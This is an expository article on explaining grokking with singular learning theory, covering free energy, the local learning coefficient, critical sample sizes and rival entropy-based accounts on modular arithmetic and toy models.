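# Grokking in singular learning theory: free energy, the local learning coefficient and the switch from memorizing to generalizing

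## Grokking, singular models and the local learning coefficient

Grokking is a large rise in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it, in small networks learning tables of arithmetic. After training accuracy reaches its maximum, little seems to change for thousands of steps before the network starts to get unseen examples right.

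Singular learning theory, developed mostly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same function. The theory gives each solution a number, the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how much room there is around the solution for weights that do almost as well. Some researchers think this number helps to explain grokking, because memorizing and generalizing solutions have different coefficients and the mathematics favours one of them. This preference still needs to be defined, and it may have nothing to do with what happens during a training run.

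### Grokking on modular addition

Much of the work on grokking uses modular addition. For a prime p, an input is a pair (a, b) of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the right answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The whole task is a table with p² entries. The experimenter trains the network on a random subset of the entries and tests it on the rest. The network gets each number as a bare symbol, with no information that 5 comes after 4, so Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku.

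*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) sets p = 53, a convenient size. The addition table modulo 53 has 53² = 2,809 entries (for example, 30 + 40 = 17). The networks train on a random 40% of them, about 1,124, and random guessing gets roughly 2% right. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks and 168 of them grokked, about a third, so grokking is far from automatic even in a setting that people chose because it produces grokking.

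Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, also used p = 53 and averaged their curves over 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed poor for a long time and then rose sharply. The delay can be much longer. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, the network was close to perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to become close to perfect on the other half. For that run they left out weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, to show how late the change can come.

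The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues looked at training sets of around 25–30% of the entries. In that range, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise nearly together. Grokking is typical of dataset sizes close to the smallest from which the network can generalize within the available training time. Researchers still use much the same set-up. For example, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the delay on addition modulo 97, with half the pairs used for training.

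A memorizing solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training examples but does poorly on unseen ones. It can be something like a lookup table. A generalizing solution fits the training examples and also gets the unseen ones right. For example, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a small transformer that learns to do modular addition with a "clock" algorithm made of Fourier components, which in effect turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Both kinds of solution have training loss near zero, so we can't use the training loss to distinguish them.

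### Likelihood, posterior and free energy

Let w stand for all the weights of a network together, d for how many there are, and n for the number of training examples. On each input the network gives a probability to every possible answer. The likelihood of w is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers over the whole training set. Averaging the negative logarithms gives the training loss:

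L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The likelihood is then exp(−n L_n(w)). A network that gives equal probability to each of 53 answers has a loss of log 53, about 3.97, and its likelihood on 1,124 examples is about e^(−4463). A network that gives probability 1 to every correct answer has loss 0 and likelihood 1. The same formula covers squared-error loss if we treat that loss as the negative log-likelihood of a model with Gaussian noise.

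The prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over weights that expresses which settings are plausible before any data come in. The posterior is the distribution given the data, and is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all the networks, weighted by the posterior, instead of picking one network.

Now take a region U of weight space, say the neighbourhood of one solution. Its posterior weight before normalization, and its free energy, are

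Z_n(U) = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw (the integral running over U)

F_n(U) = −log Z_n(U)

When U is the whole space, Z_n is the marginal likelihood of the model, and the corresponding free energy is called the model's free energy. When comparing two regions, only the difference in their free energies matters. A region whose free energy is lower by 7 holds about 1,100 times as much posterior mass. A region can have low free energy because it contains some extremely good weights or a vast number of fairly good ones, and everything that follows depends on the second possibility. A basin is the neighbourhood of low training loss around one solution, and a phase is a region of weight space that one kind of solution dominates.

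### Why networks are singular

Textbook statistics deals with regular models, which Watanabe (2012) defines by two requirements in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. Different parameters must give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, must be positive definite, so that every small change has some effect. When a model meets both requirements, its posterior approaches a Gaussian around a single best parameter as data accumulate. A model that fails either requirement is singular.

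Neural networks fail both, and it is easy to see why. Many of them use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any α > 0,

ReLU(x) = (1/α) ReLU(αx)

So multiplying all the weights going into a hidden unit by α and dividing the weights coming out of it by α leaves the function unchanged. The best weights therefore lie along curves or higher-dimensional sets, never at isolated points, and the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue along them.

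This symmetry proves that the network is singular, but it matters little in the theory. The network of Cullen and colleagues at p = 53 has 106 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 53 outputs, and so 162,816 weights. It squares its hidden units instead of applying ReLU, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α² leaves the function unchanged. That gives 1,024 free directions out of 162,816, and memorizing and generalizing solutions both have them. Daniel Murfet, a researcher in the field at the University of Melbourne, said in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that the scaling symmetry is generic and rather boring. He said the theory gets interesting because different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy (ways to vary the weights without changing the function).

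A hidden unit that the network doesn't need is a good example. If either its incoming or its outgoing weights are all zero, the other group can take any values. Two flat pieces of the optimal set cross where both groups are zero, because either group can move away from zero but not both together. No Gaussian describes the posterior near such a crossing.

### The local learning coefficient

What the theory needs is a way of measuring degeneracy that still works at crossings. It measures volume. Let w₀ be a local minimum of the population loss L, the average loss over all the data the source could produce. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

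V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Watanabe had defined such a coefficient for a model as a whole, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, brought it down to single solutions. When m = 1, halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so they also read λ as a number of bits: how much more information it takes to specify the solution to twice the precision.

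Two small losses can be worked by hand. Take first

L = w₁² + w₂²

The weights with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1 and there is no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

Now take

L = w₁²w₂²

on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. This is, up to a constant, the squared error of about the smallest network there is, one that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the right output is always zero. The loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε. Write δ for √ε and look at the quarter of the square where both weights are positive. For w₁ below δ every value of w₂ will do, which contributes an area of δ. For w₁ between δ and 1, w₂ has to stay below δ/w₁, and integrating that contributes δ log(1/δ). Four such quarters give

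V(ε) = 4δ (1 + log(1/δ)) = 2√ε (−log ε) + 4√ε

As ε shrinks the first term wins, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross-shaped region around the axes has an area of about 0.22. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 and the cross's by a factor of about 7.

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives two rules that confirm both results. For losses that depend on separate weights, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smallest of them. The loss w² in one variable has λ = 1/2, since the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε. The sum of two such losses therefore has λ = 1, and the product has λ = 1/2, with m = 2 because both factors have the same coefficient. The product rule also shows that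 λ depends on more than the shape of the optimal set. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero on the same two axes as w₁²w₂² but has coefficient 1/4, because the loss rises more slowly away from the axis w₂ = 0.

In a regular model, the loss near the optimum is a quadratic bowl in all d directions. The good weights fill an ellipsoid whose width is of order √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2 at every solution. Because λ then depends only on the number of parameters, it can't be used to distinguish one solution from another. If the network of 162,816 weights were regular, λ would be 81,408 whether it had memorized or generalized. In a singular model with a prior that is positive on the optimal set, λ is at most d/2. Researchers use formulas like the ones above to find λ for real networks only in special cases, and mostly estimate it by sampling weights near the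 solution.

People often say that a solution with low λ is "simpler", and the word needs care. Lau and colleagues built a one-parameter model that shows why:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a very simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, because w⁸ is so flat around zero that a wide range of weights gives nearly the same table. A low λ means that a function is easy for this particular model to implement. They acknowledge that the example looks contrived next to a real network, but it shows that, in grokking, one can't infer that a memorizing solution has the higher coefficient just because lookup tables are complicated. One has to measure or derive the coefficient for the network in question.

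### The free-energy expansion and the λ/n law

The link between volume and posterior mass is a theorem of Watanabe's. As n grows,

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where w₀ minimizes the population loss and the last term stays bounded in probability.

A rough argument shows where the terms come from. With n examples, the likelihood of w relative to that of w₀ is roughly exp(−n × excess loss), so only weights whose excess loss is within about 1/n contribute much to the integral. The integral is then about exp(−n L_n(w₀)) times V(1/n), where V(1/n) is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm of this product gives the expansion. As n grows, the tolerance 1/n shrinks, and λ measures how fast the volume of these weights shrinks with it.

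At equal loss, a lower λ therefore means more posterior mass. Two solutions that fit the training data equally well have the same first term. As n grows, the set of nearby weights that still fit well enough shrinks around each solution, but it shrinks more slowly around the more degenerate one. The free energies differ by about (λ_a − λ_b) log n. With n = 1,124, log n is about 7, so each unit of difference in λ changes the ratio of posterior masses by a factor of about 1,100, ignoring the bounded terms. A difference of ten units changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰. *Patterning* (2026) states that the coefficient "determines which algorithm the posterior favors among equal-loss alternatives". When the losses differ, the first term differs too. It grows with n while the second grows only with log n, so the solution with lower population loss has more posterior mass once n is large enough,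 however large its λ.

Watanabe lists the theorem's conditions. The examples must be independent draws from one source. The set of possible weights must be bounded and closed, the prior reasonably smooth, and the log-likelihood an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its own power series). The last condition, relatively finite variance, requires the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any nearby ones to have a mean square no larger than a constant times its mean. This holds if the model can represent the truth exactly or is regular at the truth. Otherwise it can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently. To use the expansion for one basin, Lau and colleagues also require w₀ to be a minimum in its neighbourhood and at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. They add that the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

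Modular addition meets these conditions only loosely. ReLU has a corner at zero and so isn't analytic, though the squaring network is. The training pairs are sampled without replacement from a table of 2,809, while the theorem lets n grow without limit. The more serious gap concerns the memorizing solution. It does badly on 60% of the table, so in general there is no reason to expect it to be a minimum of the population loss, and λ is defined at such a minimum. Cullen and colleagues apply the theory to the loss on a fixed training set, where both kinds of solution are near-minima. This is a sensible thing to try, but Watanabe's proof doesn't cover that loss.

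The same coefficient governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Watanabe shows that the expected loss on a new example equals the expected increase in free energy when n goes up by one. The term n L_n(w₀) contributes the unavoidable loss L(w₀), and λ log n contributes about λ/n. So

expected generalization error = λ/n + o(1/n)

where the error is the excess over L(w₀) and o(1/n) stands for terms that vanish faster than 1/n. With 1,124 examples, a coefficient of 100 would cost about 0.09 in log-loss per prediction.

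This law needs the same conditions, including finite variance. It gives the expected error, over possible training sets, of a predictor averaged over the whole posterior, not the error of a single trained network. It also measures error relative to L(w₀), the population loss at the model's best parameter w₀. A memorizing solution performs badly because its own population loss is high, whatever its λ. Cullen and colleagues write that the theory links lower-λ basins to lower expected generalization error. That is right for basins that are all optimal on the population, but it doesn't directly explain why one basin gets the unseen 60% of the table wrong and another gets it right.

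### Where the explanations of grokking part ways

The theory so far describes how the posterior changes with the number of samples n, but doesn't include training time. In a grokking run, n stays at 1,124 while the number of gradient steps increases. Murfet told Filan that there is currently no rigorous justification for moving from "more samples" to "more training steps"; one can predict that the two processes resemble each other and then check. Cullen and colleagues treat the two processes separately. In their account, the coefficient indicates which basin has higher posterior probability, and the optimizer's dynamics determine when the network reaches it.

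Others attribute the switch to the sample size n. At a critical n, the memorizing and generalizing phases have equal free energy, and past it the other phase is favored. But according to *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), the generic transition as n grows is to phases with lower loss and higher complexity, whereas a grokking network is supposed to end up at the simpler solution. Whether the free energy formula permits a switch to the simpler solution depends on the losses and local learning coefficients used.

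Much therefore depends on measurement, starting with which of the two solutions has the lower λ in a trained network. If a run moves from one basin to a separate, competing one, estimates of λ should change abruptly around the time test accuracy rises. If a single solution gradually loses unneeded complexity, the estimates should drift down. And if free energy affects when a network groks as well as which solution it reaches, then among networks like Lakkapragada's 168, the size of the free-energy drop should partly predict how long each one took to grok.

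## The view that the posterior switches solutions at a critical sample size

In a regular model, more data only narrows the posterior around a single point. Murfet told Filan that in a singular model, most of the posterior probability should jump to another region of weight space, with a qualitatively different kind of solution, as more samples change the best trade-off between accuracy and complexity. One explanation of grokking treats it as such a jump, from a memorizing region to a generalizing one, at a critical number of training examples.

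### Internal model selection

Statisticians often choose between two models by comparing their free energies. Watanabe compared regions of a single model's weight space in the same way. Chen, Lau and colleagues call this principle internal model selection in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

Divide the weight space into a finite number of phases, and let w_α be the point with the lowest population loss in phase α. The integral that defines Z_n is then a sum of one integral per phase, so

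F_n = −log Σ exp(−F_n(α)) ≈ min F_n(α)

where the sum and the minimum run over the phases. The approximation is good because the largest exponential swamps the others. If two phases have free energies of 90 and 97, for example, the exact total is 89.999. The phase with the lowest free energy usually holds nearly all the posterior mass, and in this sense the posterior "selects" it.

Watanabe's expansion applies to each phase separately:

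F_n(α) ≈ n L(w_α) + λ_α log n + c_α

Here c_α collects the terms of lower order than log n. Some of them aren't constant, but log log n only rises from 1.67 to 1.93 as n goes from 200 to 1,000, so treating them as constant introduces little error. Chen and colleagues also use the population loss in place of the training loss when they compare phases.

Now take two phases, α and β, and write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the values at β minus the values at α. The two free energies are equal when

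nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

and the n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. If the constants match, the equation becomes

n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL

The left side is positive for any n above 1, so the right side must be too, which means that if β has the lower loss, it must have the higher coefficient. With few samples, α has the lower free energy because it is simpler and its extra loss adds little, but past the critical sample size β's free energy is lower. As *Why neural networks obey Occam's razor* points out, a less accurate solution can therefore hold more posterior mass than the most accurate one at finite n.

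In an example Murfet gave Filan, the loss near each minimum looks like a sum of squares, so λ is half the number of squares. The best minimum uses ten squares and a slightly worse one uses eight, so their coefficients are 5 and 4. If their losses differ by 0.01, the critical sample size satisfies n/log n = 100, so n is about 647. If the losses differ by only 0.001, the posterior doesn't switch to the more accurate but more complex minimum until n is about 9,100.

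In this vocabulary, a phase transition happens when two phases swap places in the ranking of all phases by free energy. The transition is global if the two phases hold the top two places and local otherwise. Most of the posterior mass moves only in a global transition.

### Pentagons and hexagons

The expansion describes what happens as n goes to infinity, but a switch happens at a finite n, where terms that nobody has calculated could shift or remove it. Murfet said this had made it reasonable to doubt whether such transitions occur even in toy systems. Chen and colleagues looked for one in a network small enough to work out by hand.

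They used the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In their version the network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time, and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The matrix W has six columns, one for each input, which we can picture as arrows in a plane. W's 12 entries and the six biases in b make 18 parameters.

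The low-loss solutions are regular polygons. In the 6-gon, the arrows point to the corners of a hexagon and the network represents every input. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In variants marked with a plus sign, the bias for an ignored input is 1/12, the input's average value, so the network always guesses that average.

For the 5-gon and 6-gon, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the whole figure never changes the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 such directions and λ = 8.5. The 5-gon has three more free directions, because the unused arrow can move as long as it stays short, and the unused bias can take any negative value. That leaves 14 directions in which the loss rises, so λ = 7.

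| Solution | Loss L | λ | Prior term in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon | 0.10417 | about 5 | 2.003 |
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.378 |

The last column comes from the prior. Chen and colleagues used a standard normal prior, which makes large weights less plausible. It adds half the squared length of the weight vector to the free energy, apart from a constant that all the phases share. The hexagon needs longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon, so the prior adds more to its free energy. The rest of c is poorly understood, and they assumed that the prior accounts for most of the difference in c between phases.

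For the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, ΔL = −0.02055, Δλ = 1.5 and Δc = 2.7535. The equation is then

−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0

and its solution is n = 601. Without Δc, n/log n would have to equal 73, which happens at about n = 445. So the constants, which vanish in importance as n goes to infinity, move the answer by about a third here. Near the crossing, each unit of error in Δc shifts it by about 55 samples.

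To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior with a Markov chain method. At each sample size they drew ten datasets, ran six chains on each and kept 3,000 samples per dataset. They sorted the samples into phases by counting the corners of the polygon and the positive biases. The dominant phase changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

That is good agreement for an asymptotic formula. The constants left out of the calculation would need to total only about 1.8 to put the true crossing as late as 700. But below n = 400 it became hard to tell which phase a sample belonged to, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the match there. The test also used a network with 18 parameters whose phases are all known, which is about as favourable a case as one could choose.

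The word "jump" can also be misleading, because the odds change gradually as examples are added a few at a time. According to the formula, the odds of the 5-gon against the 6-gon are 10 to 1 at n = 471, even at n = 601, and 1 to 10 at n = 727. The switch therefore takes about 250 samples, more than 40% of the critical sample size.

Larger differences in λ make the switch sharper. At the crossing, the log-odds change by ΔL + Δλ/n per added sample. Combining this with the crossing equation gives the width of the 10-to-1 band as a fraction of the critical sample size:

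width / n ≈ 4.6 / (Δλ (log n − 1) + Δc)

For the polygons this is 0.42. For two phases of a bigger network with matching constants, a Δλ of 100 and a critical sample size of 1,124, it would be less than 0.01, or about nine samples. The training loss varies between datasets, so the crossing would occur at a somewhat different n for each. But for any one dataset, a transition between phases of very different complexity should look like a jump.

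### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues also trained the toy model with stochastic gradient descent. The loss stayed on plateaus, each at the loss of a known polygon, and fell suddenly from one to the next. The estimated local learning coefficient rose at each fall. The networks thus moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, in the same order as the posterior does when the sample size n grows.

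This led them to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that when a network in training moves from one phase to another, the posterior has a transition between the same two phases at some sample size. They call the posterior's transition the antecedent of the one seen in training. They catalogued eight kinds of transition during training and checked whether the free-energy curves crossed for each. The analysis supported an antecedent for six. It was inconclusive for the other two, both between four-cornered solutions, because the crossings would occur at very small n, where the result depends heavily on the constants.

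The evidence is suggestive, but the hypothesis is weak, in that a transition in training implies one in the posterior but not the reverse. Chen and colleagues write that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition, since the two regions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them. Their best example of a posterior transition is from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, and they never saw a network make that move in training. They allow that it may happen with low probability at each step.

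Training can leave networks at solutions with little posterior mass, as the table shows. For the training sets of 1,000 examples, the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times as much posterior mass as the 5-gon, yet networks at the 5-gon stayed there or moved to the 5⁺-gon. At this sample size, the 5⁺-gon has only about one-thirtieth of the 5-gon's mass. The curves for the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon cross only at about n = 1,594, well past the sample size at which the 6-gon overtakes both.

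None of this contradicts the hypothesis, because a crossing exists at some n. But it means we can't use the critical sample size to predict which transition a network will make on a given training set. Gradient descent follows the loss, and the 5⁺-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon.

### The same trade-off in a transformer

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) later used the trade-off to explain a change between two solutions in much larger networks, transformers with 2.65 million parameters. They trained the transformers on sequences of input-output pairs. Within a sequence, each output is a fixed linear function of the input plus noise, and the network has to infer the function from the earlier pairs. Each training run uses only M different functions, which they call tasks.

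One good way to do this is ridge regression, which estimates the function from the pairs alone and works equally well for functions not seen in training. The other is to memorize the M tasks and average over them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far. Memorizing always has the lower loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, and its complexity presumably increases because there is more to memorize.

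With few tasks, the networks learned the memorizing method directly. For M between 16 and 128, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. For M of 362 or more, they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain all three patterns with the log-odds of the two solutions, given by the crossing equation without its constant. When the memorizing method has both lower loss and lower λ, the log-odds never favour ridge regression. When it has lower loss but higher λ, ridge regression should come first and the memorizing method later. When its advantage in loss is tiny, the crossing should come so late that training ends before it.

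Carroll and colleagues then estimated λ for the fully trained networks. The memorizing method's coefficient rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the detour through ridge regression first appeared. The explanation requires this ordering, and the estimates could easily have contradicted it. But the comparison is only qualitative, because they didn't sample the posterior or predict the step at which a network would switch. The memorizing method's estimated coefficient also unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32. Finally, the formula implies that the posterior must eventually favor the memorizing method for every finite M, yet the networks trained on many tasks showed no sign of leaving ridge regression. They suggest that the reason could be limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

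### Grokking as a first-order transition

For grokking, phase α is the set of memorizing solutions, phase β is the set of generalizing solutions, and n is the number of table entries in the training set. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) state the idea most plainly in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, the first version of their basin-selection paper. When two basins have comparable training loss, the posterior increasingly concentrates on the one with the smaller learning coefficient as n grows. This can cause a sharp switch at a critical sample size, which they describe as a first-order Bayesian phase transition.

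Lakkapragada applies the idea to a training run. He starts from the same minimum over phases and describes a network in training as constantly lowering its free energy by trading loss against complexity. He then assigns one free energy to the weights when the network has only memorized and another to the weights after it has grokked. This treats two moments of training as two phases of the posterior, although the sample size n is the same at both.

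The view is attractive because grokking is abrupt and, as Power and colleagues found, its delay depends steeply on the amount of data. A critical sample size would explain a threshold in the amount of data, and competition between two separate basins would explain the abruptness. The match is incomplete because the crossings in the toy model and the transformers go towards higher λ, while grokking is supposed to go towards lower λ. Carroll and colleagues say their trade-off covers a move towards lower λ only with the help of lower-order terms.

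The name "first-order" comes from physics. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain it with water vapour turning to liquid. A system of many parts has a large-scale property, such as density, and a function that works like a free energy has minima at certain values of that property. Before a first-order transition, the function has two distinct minima, one for vapour and one for liquid, and at the transition the higher minimum becomes the lower one. In a continuous transition, a single minimum shifts or splits.

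The crossing of two phases in the posterior fits this description, and it also has the discontinuous first derivative that "first-order" refers to. The free energy follows the curve of the lowest phase, so it has a corner where two curves cross. Its slope, which is in effect the expected loss on a new example, changes abruptly there. At n = 601 the slope is about 0.080 along the 5-gon's curve and 0.062 along the 6-gon's. Ignoring the smoothing over 250 samples, the learner's expected test loss therefore falls by more than a fifth at the switch. This is the closest thing in the theory to the sudden improvement seen in grokking, except that it happens as n increases.

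Rubin and colleagues also argue that grokking is first-order, but without using local learning coefficients. They study networks trained with added noise until they reach equilibrium, which is equivalent to sampling from a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior. One network learns modular addition and has squared hidden units, like the one Cullen and colleagues used. The other learns a cubic function. In their analysis, the competition takes place within individual hidden units. At first, every unit fluctuates around a state that carries no information about the task. Past the transition, some units move to a state that encodes a useful feature while the rest stay put, much as droplets coexist with vapour. With more data, all of them move.

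For the cubic task they calculate where this starts. It depends on the single quantity

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴ d N)

where d is the input dimension, N the number of hidden units, σ² the noise variance and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. In the case they work out, the transition comes at u ≈ 30.2. The critical sample size is therefore proportional to the noise variance and to the square root of the width, so a network four times as wide needs twice the data. This is a more specific prediction than the free-energy expansion gives for any network that groks.

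However, the calculation replaces sums over training examples with averages over the whole data source. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test performance, though they report that the same change in the hidden units occurs with finite datasets, where the difference is visible. Their theory describes a sudden start to feature learning. The earlier state, in which the units haven't learned the task's features, isn't quite the same as a basin where the network has memorized its examples.

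*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct search for a threshold in the amount of data. Bi and colleagues point out that a steep curve from a system of one size can't establish a phase transition, because a smooth change can look steep too. They therefore compared systems of several sizes, as physicists do. Their task was modular addition, with the prime p as the size and the fraction of the addition table used for training as the control variable. They trained small transformers for up to 40,000 steps on each combination of 13 primes and 10 fractions, with 50 random seeds per combination. For each network, they measured how strongly its internal activity on held-out inputs was concentrated in its five strongest directions, since networks that generalize on this task tend to use a few Fourier components.

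As p increased, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity became steeper and settled near a common training fraction. At a true transition, a statistic of the spread across seeds should have the same value for every p. The curves of this statistic for different p crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. A denser set of runs, with primes up to 397, put the crossing at about 0.42, with much closer agreement across values of p. The variation between seeds also peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing with p, whereas it would have leveled off if the change were smooth.

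So modular addition does seem to have a critical amount of data, at roughly two fifths of the table. If the same fractions apply at p = 53, the boundary is between about 1,100 and 1,170 pairs. Lakkapragada's training sets of 1,124 pairs would fall in that range, which might help explain why only a third of his networks grokked, though his architecture was different.

Bi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transition is first-order. One statistic suggested a continuous transition in the first set of runs, but a first-order one for the largest primes in the second. If the transition were first-order, some runs near the boundary should end in one state and some in another, so the measurements should form two clusters, but they formed only one at p = 307 and p = 397.

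## The view that generalizing solutions fill more of parameter space and training is slow to reach them

A rival explanation of grokking is that generalizing solutions already fill far more of weight space than memorizing ones while the network is still memorizing. A Bayesian learner with the same training set would then generalize straight away, so this explanation doesn't require a switch in preference from memorizing to generalizing solutions. On this view, the network memorizes first because gradient descent lowers the training loss quickly but takes a long time to reach the much larger region where networks generalize.

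### Entropy as a measure of volume

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, develop this idea by analogy with physics. They treat a network as a physical system whose moving parts are its weights and whose energy is the training loss. Its entropy S(L, A) is the logarithm of the volume of weight space in which the training loss is L and the test accuracy is A. If the prior is uniform over a bounded region, the free energy of these weights is, up to a constant,

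F(L, A) = nL − S(L, A)

At equal loss, the test accuracy with the higher entropy therefore has more posterior mass.

Zhang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on half the entries of three tables modulo 67: x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. The networks grokked the first two and never learned the third.

Drawing weights at random would almost never produce a network that fits 2,244 training pairs, so the paper uses Wang-Landau molecular dynamics. This method divides the plane of log training loss and test accuracy into bins and keeps a running estimate of the entropy in each. The weights move with momentum and random noise. Each visit to a bin raises its estimate, and a force pushes the weights towards bins with lower estimates. Bins with a large volume get more visits at first, so their estimates rise until the force cancels their advantage. Once the weights visit all bins equally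 often, the estimates equal the true entropies up to a constant. For addition, this took 60 million steps, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per million.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had already applied a similar method to a small network. At low training loss, typical weights did much better on the test set than weights found by training.

### The missing barrier

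On the two learnable tables, training with AdamW, a common optimizer that includes weight decay, traced an L on the plane. The loss fell while test accuracy stayed low, and then accuracy rose while the loss stayed low. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy while accuracy rose. At low loss, entropy was highest at an accuracy far above that of the network in training. They call this highest-entropy state the equilibrium.

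This counts against a first-order transition, which needs two competing minima of the free energy. At a fixed loss, nL is constant, so two minima of F would be two peaks of S with a dip between them. The sampled landscape had only one connected region of high entropy, and the memorizing network was on its slope, with no barrier to keep it there. The equilibrium accuracy also changed continuously with the training loss, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking isn't first-order, and suggest that Rubin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they used different networks and data.

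The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The landscape is for training on half the table, while Bi and colleagues found the boundary at about two fifths. Well past a first-order transition, the less favored minimum can become shallow and disappear, so the lack of a barrier at one half doesn't rule one out at two fifths. A plot of only two quantities can also hide barriers, because weights with the same loss and accuracy may lie in separate pockets, and the entropy adds up all of their volumes. A smooth slope on the plot therefore doesn't guarantee an easy path from the weights that AdamW found.

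Volume also doesn't favor generalization on every task. On the table for x³ + xy² + y, the equilibrium state failed to generalize too, though some states got about 20% of the unseen entries right, against 1.5% for guessing. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, prove a more extreme result about random Latin squares, tables in which every symbol occurs once in each row and column. If the learner sees a fixed fraction of the table, the chance of reaching any fixed accuracy on the rest goes to zero as the table grows. For the addition table, which is also a Latin square, they prove that even the worst of the smallest-norm solutions gets nearly all the unseen entries right in the same limit.

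### Slow relaxation and escape over a barrier

If a barrier separated memorizing solutions from generalizing ones, a network would stay in the memorizing basin until noise in training happened to push it out. The wait would vary randomly, with no steady progress towards generalizing, and a network trained without noise might never leave. In slow relaxation, the network can make progress at every step, but the steps are tiny.

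Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. When a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to form a crystal, it becomes a disordered glass, which then changes slowly towards a more stable state. In a network, the rapid fall in training loss corresponds to the cooling. Once the loss is near zero, the gradients are small, so the weights hardly move even though nothing blocks them.

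To check the analogy, they rescaled the weights to a norm of 30 after every step, which largely removes grokking. The network then stayed close to the equilibrium curve as its loss fell, as the glass account predicts. However, the constraint also excludes the most severe memorizing states, which left the network less room to fall far below the curve.

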